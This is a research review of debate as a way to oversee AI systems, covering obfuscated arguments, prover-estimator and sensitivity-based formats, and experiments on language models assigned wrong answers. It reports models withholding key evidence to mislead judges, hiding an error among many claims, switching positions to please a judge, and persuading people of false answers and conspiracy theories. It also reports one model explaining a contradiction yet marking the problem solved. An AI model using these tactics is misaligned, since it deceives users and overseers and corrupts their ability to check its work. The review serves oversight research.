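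Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. If the debaters are perfect and have unlimited computing power, it extends the problems that a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. In practice, it is mainly useful against vagueness and shifts of meaning. A debater might still avoid saying anything specific enough to contradict. Barnes and colleagues hoped that such a debater would lose, because it should not be able to rely on a claim later if it will not say whether the claim is true.

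The team was less sure how cross-examination would affect training. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent can't predict them. This is hard to achieve if the opponent is another copy of the same model, and the team suspected that the game has no stable solution. They also worried about telling judges to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. Judges might then reward complete honesty but not a debater that was only less dishonest than before, so training would have no gradual path towards honesty.

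### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater that knows what is wrong with the other side's argument, but sometimes it doesn't know. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the experiments with Paul Christiano, once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Her honest side could show that, without friction, unequal jets would make a perpetual motion machine possible. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

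Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often construct such obfuscated arguments. One of their examples, slightly adapted here, uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors may be beyond any computer. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime anyway. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which one is false.

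The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere and that each statement has a 1% chance of being the error. Cross-examination doesn't help, because a copy of the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either. If the debate moves on to one of the ranges, the dishonest debater divides it into 100 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. By the time the judge has a single possible factor to check, there is practically no chance that it is a real one.

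Now suppose the honest debater has the long argument, a 100-step proof that the quick test is reliable, and every step is correct. The dishonest debater replies that there is probably an error somewhere, though it can't say where. The honest debater truthfully said the same thing about the 100 ranges.

A judge could try to tell the two cases apart by checking steps at random. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to have one error or none. After checking ten steps and finding no error, the judge should still put the chance of an error at 47%. That chance falls below 10% only after 89 steps without an error, so the judge would have to do most of the checking that debate was supposed to avoid.

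Barnes and Christiano did not expect the example with the large number to fool a judge, because a proof about a test looks very different from a search for factors, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that someone would have found any mistake in the proof. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile, partly because an expert's real reasons may include intuitions that a layperson does not share. The team had written about 30 claims for one honest argument when less than half of it was worked out. The two sides' probabilities for individual claims differed by no more than about 100% against 96%.

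A debater needs little skill to build an argument that hides an error among many claims. To defend a false answer, it can pick some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claim both that A is true and that A implies the answer. Exactly one of these claims is false. The debater then splits each claim in two in a similar way, which gives four claims with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each more than 99.9% likely to be true. This is a powerful form of evasion because the debater can answer every question without revealing the error.

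### Writing out every step

One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. In the simplest version of the debates in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater does this, the other names a step that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find the error because checking the whole argument takes about as much work as writing it.

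In many arguments, people would disagree about whether a step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its method. For each study, the first debater predicts what share of people would agree that it is flawed. Suppose it predicts 75%. The second debater can accept this or object. If it objects, the debate ends and human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

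"Doubly" refers to the effort required of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. When human judgements vary, the theorem guarantees that a debater honestly defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while one defending a false claim against an honest opponent wins at most 40%. Running the debate several times and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

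The number of human judgements needed can be large even though it is fixed. It depends on how much the final answer could change if those judgements shifted slightly. Even if the answer would shift no more than the judgements do, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than needed in practice, but the theorem does not establish how small they could be.

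After training, the two debaters continue to check answers without a human judge. Users trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects, so the second debater's silence counts as a full concession. Users can therefore rely on that silence only as far as the second debater is willing and able to find faults.

This format prevents a debater from hiding an error that neither side can find. The debater also has less room to shift the argument's meaning, because it is in writing before the opponent attacks it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is too long to write out. A debater that had written a large program, for instance, would have to document how and why every part works. A debater can also still tell the truth selectively, as in the work of Holland and colleagues, because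 the opponent can object only to a prediction that is noticeably wrong. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and it does not cover questions on which people are consistently mistaken.

### Putting a number on doubt

In ordinary debates, a debater can lose for admitting doubt. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true, which an honest debater rates at 98% and a dishonest one at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. They therefore proposed scoring probabilities by a rule that punishes confident mistakes more severely. Under the standard logarithmic rule, the honest debater's average penalty is about 0.10 and the exaggerator's about 0.18.

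Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a whole debate format around such probabilities. It does not require anyone to write out the full argument. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it.
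3. The estimator says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the claim the prover picked, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

When the prover calls a probability too high or too low, it gains the size of the error if it is right about the direction and loses the same amount if it is wrong. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability and the human judgement. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its answers about the smaller claims.

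In the example of the 100 ranges, the estimator can now say that exactly one of the prover's statements is false and that it can't identify which one. Each statement then has a 99% probability of being true, but the probability that all 100 are true is zero. The prover has to pick a statement and might claim that 99% is too low. If a person could judge that statement directly, the prover would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so on average it would gain nothing. Unlike the honest debater in the earlier example, the estimator does not lose by admitting that it can't find the error.

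But a dishonest estimator can say the same about an honest proof in 100 steps. The honest prover can pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low, but it gains only 0.01. That may not make up for what the estimator gained earlier by giving the true conclusion a low probability, so the prover could lose even though its proof is correct.

This is why the format needs the stability assumption. An argument has a sensitivity of 4 if the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance, and the same ratio holds for other small percentages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so the sensitivity is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a sensitivity of 100, because a 1% chance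 of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

The format rejects overly sensitive arguments, even correct ones, because it has no way to distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The prover needs to find only one argument that is stable enough, and training should push it towards such arguments. For example, a prover defending a program might offer many tests that together make a bug unlikely, instead of a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct. The estimator would then only have to judge how much the tests prove, not find a bug.

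If the prover has a stable argument and can answer all the smaller claims in it, it can earn at least a known minimum reward by being honest, whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with comparable computing power can hold down the prover's average reward, even when the argument is obfuscated. But in the proof, each extra claim in a round multiplies the estimator's work by about eight, so the theorem is meant for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator must adapt to the particular prover it faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator several times as often as the prover.

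The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments and also borrows from cross-examination by making the prover supply its evidence in the last round without seeing the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for the prover to adjust its story to the point under attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list two problems as unsolved: people make some mistakes consistently, and a prover might hide information in its smaller claims.

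### Training a prover and an estimator

A theorem about the best strategies does not show that language models will learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play both roles, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend a proposed answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model that is very small by current standards. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided whether a claim was true.

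Guan and Hou trained the estimator for up to 100 rounds to match its probabilities to the stronger models' verdicts. Every fifth round, they also used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for arguments that led to correct answers. If training had worked, the estimator's probabilities should have become more accurate and the prover's reward should have risen.

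Neither happened. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and Guan and Hou suggest that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. With models of three billion and eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the estimators' scores still fluctuated widely and the provers' rewards stayed near zero. The larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

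A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first smaller claim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next one was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the whole passage.

Guan and Hou believe the problem lies in the gap between the theory's incentives and how models learn. Badly chosen smaller claims made the stronger models' verdicts unreliable, which gave the estimator poor examples to learn from. Having learned little, the estimator gave the prover only a weak signal about which arguments to use. As a next step, they propose training the estimator on clean examples first and holding it fixed before the two debaters learn together.

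Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, not simply a result of using small models, but their evidence doesn't settle this. They list the size of the models and the shortness of the debates among the likely causes, and a model that cannot judge a claim about a passage in front of it may just be too weak for the task. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover smaller claims that do not support the original one. Because they did not test arguments with deliberately hidden errors, their results are better evidence of how hard the format is to train than of whether it prevents obfuscation.

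### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a format that gives the second debater an easier job and doesn't use the estimator's probabilities. The first debater breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the second debater shows that the argument is too sensitive, the first loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the end, a person judges a single simple claim.

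Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that says most published papers support a statistical assumption. Suppose it says that two-thirds do, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support are wrongly counted. An opponent that doesn't know which ones they are can check one of the claimed papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. But if the agent says that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one wrongly counted paper would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

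If each claim depends in this way on 99 smaller ones and the debate has three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, a single debate has at least a one-in-64 chance of catching a false answer. Running about 293 debates raises that chance to 99%. One loss is enough to reject the answer, because an honest first debater with a correct answer and a suitable argument never loses.

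This guarantee holds for each individual question, something prover-estimator debate could not offer. Following the rules honestly is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because the second debater no longer has to adapt to the first. They did not train any models, so they have not tested whether the format would avoid the difficulties Guan and Hou ran into.

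Li and colleagues also proved that no other format that relies on people's judgements, without examining how they reach them, can do much better on these problems. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any such rules. An opponent may not be needed when the argument is stable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents methods for checking a single AI system, one of which works when the result would stay the same despite errors in a small share of the human judgements. Unlike debate, this method requires everyone to know in advance exactly which computation the system should carry out.

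The new format handles obfuscated arguments well, but it treats every claim as having one fixed meaning, so dealing with a debater that shifts the meaning of its words would still require something like cross-examination. Some true answers, including many mathematical results, have only fragile arguments behind them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for these and save debate for questions that depend on human judgement.

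The rules may even give a debater with a true but fragile case a reason to exaggerate. A debater that truthfully says 50 of 99 papers support its claim loses at once. If it says 66 do, its argument passes the sensitivity test, and an opponent that checks one of the 66 at random has only a 24% chance of picking one of the 16 that don't support the claim. The exaggeration would therefore usually succeed in a single debate. Repeating the debate would almost certainly expose it, but the debater would then lose even though its main claim was true.

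## What do language models do when they must defend a wrong answer?

Cross-examination and similar rules are meant for debaters that will try anything to win. When researchers assigned language models wrong answers to defend, however, the models often admitted during the debate that the answers were wrong. Under other conditions, the same models defended wrong answers skilfully by not mentioning the evidence against them.

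### The reading experiment

Khan and colleagues took the science-fiction stories for their debates from QuALITY, a collection of comprehension questions about long texts. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them. A typical story is about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

The researchers wanted questions that were hard for a hurried reader but had a clear answer. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story had. They used only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one from the four possible answers to each question.

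In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. A debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. Software checked the quotations, so a debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented quotation as real. Consultants worked the same way, but their speeches were twice as long to make up for the missing opponent.

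Some judges saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers trained and selected the 21 human judges.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time, and a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of that gap.

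Khan and colleagues also held a tournament for 20 debaters, built from several models, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. A model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. But judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

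These results support the idea that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. But a debater with a wrong answer can also lose because it stops defending that answer.

### When the wrong side gives up

Khan and colleagues report in their appendices that concessions were a frequent problem. Models conceded far more often when they had the wrong answer, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. They call this behaviour self-defeating and attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which encourages honesty and so may make a model resist arguing for something false.

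On some problems, a model conceded less openly, by introducing a subtle error to reach its assigned answer and then acknowledging the error. Concessions became more common when some debaters revised their speeches with advice from a critic, a second model that had read the story, because the advice could require improvements that were impossible for a wrong answer. Debaters with the wrong answer were also more likely to mention the critic in their speeches. An attentive judge could have used that as a clue, and the researchers rejected speeches that mentioned it.

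How often a model concedes depends heavily on the question. On exam questions such as those in MMLU, which covers subjects from law to mathematics, it can be very hard to write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues could not stop the concessions there by rewording the prompt. A long story, by contrast, usually contains some passages that seem to favour the wrong answer. Concessions were rare on QuALITY, which is one reason they recommend it for debate experiments. Even there, changing a small part of the consultants' prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of all questions. Other changes, such as making the model repeat which answer it was defending, reduced the problem.

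GPT-4 behaved similarly on MMLU's abstract algebra problems. When asked to argue for a wrong answer, it would by default give the answer away, despite instructions to stick to it. Breaking the task into four steps almost eliminated this behaviour:

1. GPT-4 answers the question as well as it can.
2. It receives a wrong answer, labelled as wrong, and lists mistakes that could have led to it.
3. It picks one mistake and explains in detail how that mistake would produce the answer.
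4. It writes out the complete faulty solution in the style of a confident student.

GPT-4 could evidently write a plausible wrong solution. It may have had trouble inventing the solution and defending it at the same time, or it may have been less willing to present a falsehood as its own view than as a student's mistake. The small test does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How concessions inflate accuracy

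Concessions by the wrong side make a debate look better than it is. Suppose, as an illustration, that the debater with the wrong answer gives up in 30% of debates. The judge gets all of these right. In the other 70%, both sides argue to the end and the judge is right 60% of the time. Judge accuracy is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72.

A researcher who saw only the 72% would overestimate how well the judge can tell a true argument from a false one. Another set of rules, under which neither side concedes and the judge is right 70% of the time, would seem slightly worse, even though its judge is much more accurate when both sides defend their answers.

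The inflation also distorts the comparison with consultancy. Every assigned debate between a right and a wrong answer has someone defending the wrong one, but only half of consultancies do. Suppose consultants defending a wrong answer also concede 30% of the time, and the judge is again right in 60% of the other cases. Concessions then settle only 15% of consultancies, and accuracy is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60, or 66%. Debate appears to beat consultancy by six percentage points, even though having an opponent has not helped the judge.

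Khan and colleagues tried giving the two debaters different prompts, telling one that its answer was incorrect and offering it tips on deception. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. By admitting this, the debater gave the judge information that the researchers had taken from their answer key.

If a model conceded every time it had the wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100%. But Khan and colleagues call such a protocol "useless" if there is no answer key and the model cannot tell which answer is right. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, so a debater would have to work out for itself that its answer was wrong. If it could not, it would have no reason to concede. In the illustration, the judge would then be left with the debates that both sides fight to the end, and would be right 60% of the time.

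A concession is more useful when the model has worked out the answer. But if the model knows the answer and readily admits it, supervisors could probably learn as much by asking it directly. They need a debate most when the model would withhold the answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models had a "propensity for honesty" and that debate might not work with deceptive ones.

For these reasons, they advise researchers to choose prompts by the debater's Elo rating instead of judge accuracy. Each debater argues for both answers, so one that always gives up when it is wrong can win at most half of its debates. This lowers its rating even though judge accuracy is perfect. Researchers who chose prompts for accuracy could therefore select prompts that make debaters give up.

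### When the wrong side hides the evidence

Consultants defending the wrong answer often did something less helpful than conceding. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 mistaken verdicts among the 953 that human judges gave in the main test. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each mistake, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded one or more causes.

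In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from the consultant. The consultant quoted passages that made the wrong answer plausible and avoided the ones that refuted it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, usually without success.

Suppose a spaceship's captain praises his robot at the start of a story and locks it in the hold at the end because he fears it. The question is whether he trusts the robot when the story ends. A consultant assigned the answer "yes" can quote the praise, and the software will verify the quote. If the judge asks whether anything in the story supports "no", the consultant can return to the praise, misleading the judge without saying anything false about the text.

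The judge cannot tell this consultant from an honest one whose story contains no contrary evidence. The same problem stops unravelling in the economics of disclosure, where sellers who are hiding something can pass for sellers who have nothing to disclose. Human consultants deceive judges in the same way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, with people as both consultants and judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

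In a debate, the opponent can quote the scene in the hold, but only if it finds the scene and sees why it matters. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly. Often this debater did not use a passage in the story that proved the answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. In 26% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer had not properly answered the opponent's arguments. In terms of the threshold model, the chance that an opponent would expose a hidden flaw was well below 100%, even when both debaters had the whole story.

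Models that often confessed were also good at concealment, probably partly because of how the researchers selected speeches. When a model writes 16 versions and a second model picks the most persuasive, a version that concedes is unlikely to be chosen, while one that leaves out the awkward passage may do well. As Khan and colleagues chose from more versions, consultants with the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than those with the right one. The researchers suggest that the models were already good at arguing for correct answers, so their deceptive arguments had more room to improve. Reinforcement learning that rewards winning would probably also push a model away from concession and towards concealment.

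### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In experiments with an answer key, a debater with the wrong answer may not know that it is wrong, and may even believe it. To separate belief from correctness, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether to break a promise to obey the law.

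The researchers first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) roughly 300 such questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent reply as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model's belief changed, which left 145. The four models debated these questions against one another, each arguing for both positions, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

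All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Models also persuaded the judge more often in consultancies when they agreed with the position they defended. Carro and colleagues take this to support the assumption behind debate that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A second test complicates this interpretation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a model had written, one for and one against its own belief, without being told which was which. It tended to find the arguments against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence, examples and attacks on the opposing side. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they doubt whether the comparison holds.

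The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge made 24 decisions on each question, with different debaters and speaking orders. On average, 84.5% of the decisions on a question favoured the same position. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. Language models plausibly also tend to share moral opinions, though the study did not test this. If they do, a debater arguing for its own belief would usually be defending a view the judge already held, and could win with a weaker argument. A debater on the other side would need a stronger argument and might still lose.

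The researchers also let models choose which position to defend before some of the debates and consultancies. Each model read a description of the judge, written to suggest that the judge would disagree with it. For example, a model that believed in doing one's duty might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantism. The models frequently abandoned their own belief for the position the judge seemed likely to favour. They rarely did so without a description. Models may argue more persuasively for what they believe, but many will drop a belief before the debate if they expect the judge to dislike it.

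The study cannot measure judge accuracy because its questions have no correct answers. It also provides little evidence about open confession, because someone defending an unpopular view on a moral dilemma has arguments to draw on, unlike someone defending a mistake in algebra.

### Confidence that rises when it should fall

A debater might also keep defending a weak case because it expects to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how well models judge their own chances. Ten models debated six policy motions, adapted from a school debating championship, in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, which the researchers asked it to treat as a bet in dollars.

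If the debaters judged their chances accurately, their two estimates of winning should add up to about 100%. The estimates averaged 72.9% each after the opening speeches, before either model had seen the other's case, and 83.3% each after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their chances above 75% by the end.

A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves.

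| Debate | Average confidence after opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies of one model, told they have a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Even models that had been told their exact chance of winning became more confident as the debate went on. People are overconfident too. The paper cites a study of American college debaters who put their chances at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

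The timing of the question may explain part of the rise. When a model gave its second and third estimates, it had just written a new speech and had not yet seen the opponent's speech from the same round. A debater should allow for the speech it hasn't seen, but the models seem to have given it too little weight. Prasad and Nguyen found that the estimates rose less, by about three points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), when the prompt told models to think about both why they would win and why the opponent could.

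The study shows that the debaters were too confident as a group, but it doesn't show which of them should have backed down. The motions had no correct answer, and the AI judges often disagreed with one another or reached different verdicts on the same debate. The models were also estimating their chance of winning, which is different from the chance that their position is right, because a good debater can expect to win with a bad case.

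Overconfidence could still make a debater less likely to admit a flaw. In the threshold model's starting case, a debater should admit a flaw if the opponent is more than 40% likely to find it. If the debater believes it has a 45% chance of winning after the flaw is exposed, when the true chance is 20%, it will admit the flaw only if the opponent is more than 80% likely to find it. This effect is an inference, because Prasad and Nguyen did not measure concessions. But their debaters became more confident after reading the case against them, as one would expect of debaters that underestimate how much an exposed flaw hurts their chances.

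### Do newer models still concede?

The models in Khan and colleagues' study date from 2023. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes four experiments from 2026 in which a model tried to persuade people of an assigned answer to a question about physics, probability, logic or general knowledge. At least the first two experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model had no opponent, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

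The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. In the earlier study, too, almost all concessions came from the side defending the wrong answer. If that side conceded in 8% of debates and the judge was right in 60% of the rest, concessions would raise accuracy only from 60% to about 63%.

In the fourth experiment, the models did not concede in any of 702 conversations. This does not prove that they had become more stubborn, because the researchers had revised the questions by then. They note that the advisers had struggled to defend some of the incorrect answers coherently. The wrong answers to the revised questions may have been easier to defend, just as the stories in QuALITY were easier to argue about than exam questions.

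The prompt may also have made concessions less likely. In the first two experiments, it permitted false statements and included an explanation that the participants had agreed to be deceived briefly and would learn the truth afterwards. A model trained to be honest has less reason to stop arguing if it accepts deception as part of its role.

When the models did not concede, they could be very persuasive. In the third experiment, each person's last conversation was about a question they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of people switched to it. Only 17% switched when they just saw a one-line message recommending the wrong answer, so the assistant's arguments had an effect beyond its recommendation.

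Debates also provide some indirect evidence. Carro and colleagues ran experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026 in which people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If the debater defending the false statement had openly given up in 30% of the debates, and readers had done no better than chance in the rest, about 65% of the final choices should have been correct. The actual share was lower, which suggests that debaters openly gave up in fewer than 30% of the debates, although the rule against drifting from the assigned position may partly explain this.

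## What changes when debaters are told to be honest or to admit known flaws?

Researchers could test this directly by planting a flaw in each debater's case, telling the debater about it, and instructing only some debaters to admit it. No published study appears to have done this. In the closest experiments, researchers have asked models to find flaws, forbidden them to concede, told them to say only what is accurate, or trained a critic after telling it to confirm correct answers. These results provide only indirect evidence about the effect of telling debaters to admit known flaws.

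### Do models mention the flaws they notice?

A debater can obey an instruction to admit known flaws only if it has noticed a flaw and can put it into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied the gap between these two abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game.

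Because the same model did all three jobs, it should have had the same knowledge in each. If it could tell that a summary was bad but could not write a valid criticism of it, it failed to express something it knew. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, and people who read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and describing them shrank as models grew.

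More recent models often describe a flaw and then give an answer that ignores it. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested this with claims about cause and effect that contained traps, such as a third factor that might explain the result. Five models named the trap in 77 to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and still gave a final answer that did not fit the diagnosis. Llama 3.3 70B named the most traps, yet it named the trap and answered accordingly in only about 42% of all cases.

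Some of the newest models do the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with problems whose facts contradict each other. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Calculation shows that one end should lift off, but a gauge reading contradicts this. GPT-6-Astra explained the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Fable 5.1 also explained it, but returned a solution and marked the problem as solved. Two smaller models did worse. Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading. The researchers had not warned the models that a problem might be faulty.

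A debater told to admit flaws could comply in the way Fable 5.1 did, by mentioning the flaw and carrying on as if it didn't matter. A careful judge might still use the admission, but a judge who looked mainly at the conclusion would miss it. The instruction may therefore also need to require debaters to explain how the flaw affects the answer.

Admissions can also get lost when several models work together. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) compares the final reports of teams of AI agents with private information collected from each agent during the task. In one run, the agents had seen a contradiction in the material, but their report mentioned none of the four it should have.

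A model's internal activity may reflect a flaw that its output never mentions. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a piece of reasoning contained a corrupted step. The probes scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet four ordinary chat models never expressed doubt in 258 pieces of reasoning each, and models trained to think at length expressed doubt only 1 to 2% of the time.

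The models may not have known about the errors as a person would. The probes were much worse at predicting whether a model would give a wrong answer. A signal that a researcher can extract also may not influence what the model writes. If so, a debater might leave out a flaw that a probe could detect, even while doing its best to follow an instruction to admit everything it knows.

### Prompts that forbid concessions

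Most researchers who have given debaters instructions about conceding have told them not to. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters often gave up wrong answers, had particular trouble when a second model advised a debater on how to revise its speech. Four changes helped:

- They repeated the assigned answer in the message that asked for a revision.
- They told the debater explicitly not to concede.
- They told the debater that it could ignore advice that would weaken its argument.
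- They told the adviser to help the debater keep defending its answer. If no quotation supported the answer, the adviser was to suggest a strategy that did not need one.

The last change shows what these prompts were for. They made debaters more persistent, whether or not the story supported them.

Minor wording changes sometimes raised the share of questions affected by concessions by 2 to 3 percentage points, and some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models.

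These effects would complicate a direct experiment. If debaters admitted a planted flaw in 3% more debates when told to do so, the difference might come from the prompt's wording and disappear with another phrasing or model. Researchers would need to try several versions of each instruction on several models.

In more recent debates with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues told each debater from the start that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement" and that winning was its primary objective. A debater could still admit a minor point, but the researchers asked it to counter its opponent's criticisms and gave it no reason to volunteer flaws in its own argument.

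### Telling a model to use only the truth

An instruction to be accurate comes closer to an instruction to admit flaws. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy instruction on OpenAI's GPT-4o while it tried to persuade people without an opponent. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Automated fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

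The researchers allowed the model to lie in one study, which had 814 participants. In the next, with 818, they told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Result | Permission to lie | Only accurate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | +11.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Change in belief when it argued against the theory | −12.9 points | −11.0 points |
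| Conversations in which it argued for the theory when told to | 97% | 85% |
| False claims among those it made for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction to be truthful greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy theories and hardly affected the case against them. One reason is that the model more often failed to defend its assigned side. The researchers read 60 of the conversations in which this happened and found that the model often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants' belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in such conversations. The model had not been told to concede, but the instruction had much the same effect as permission to do so.

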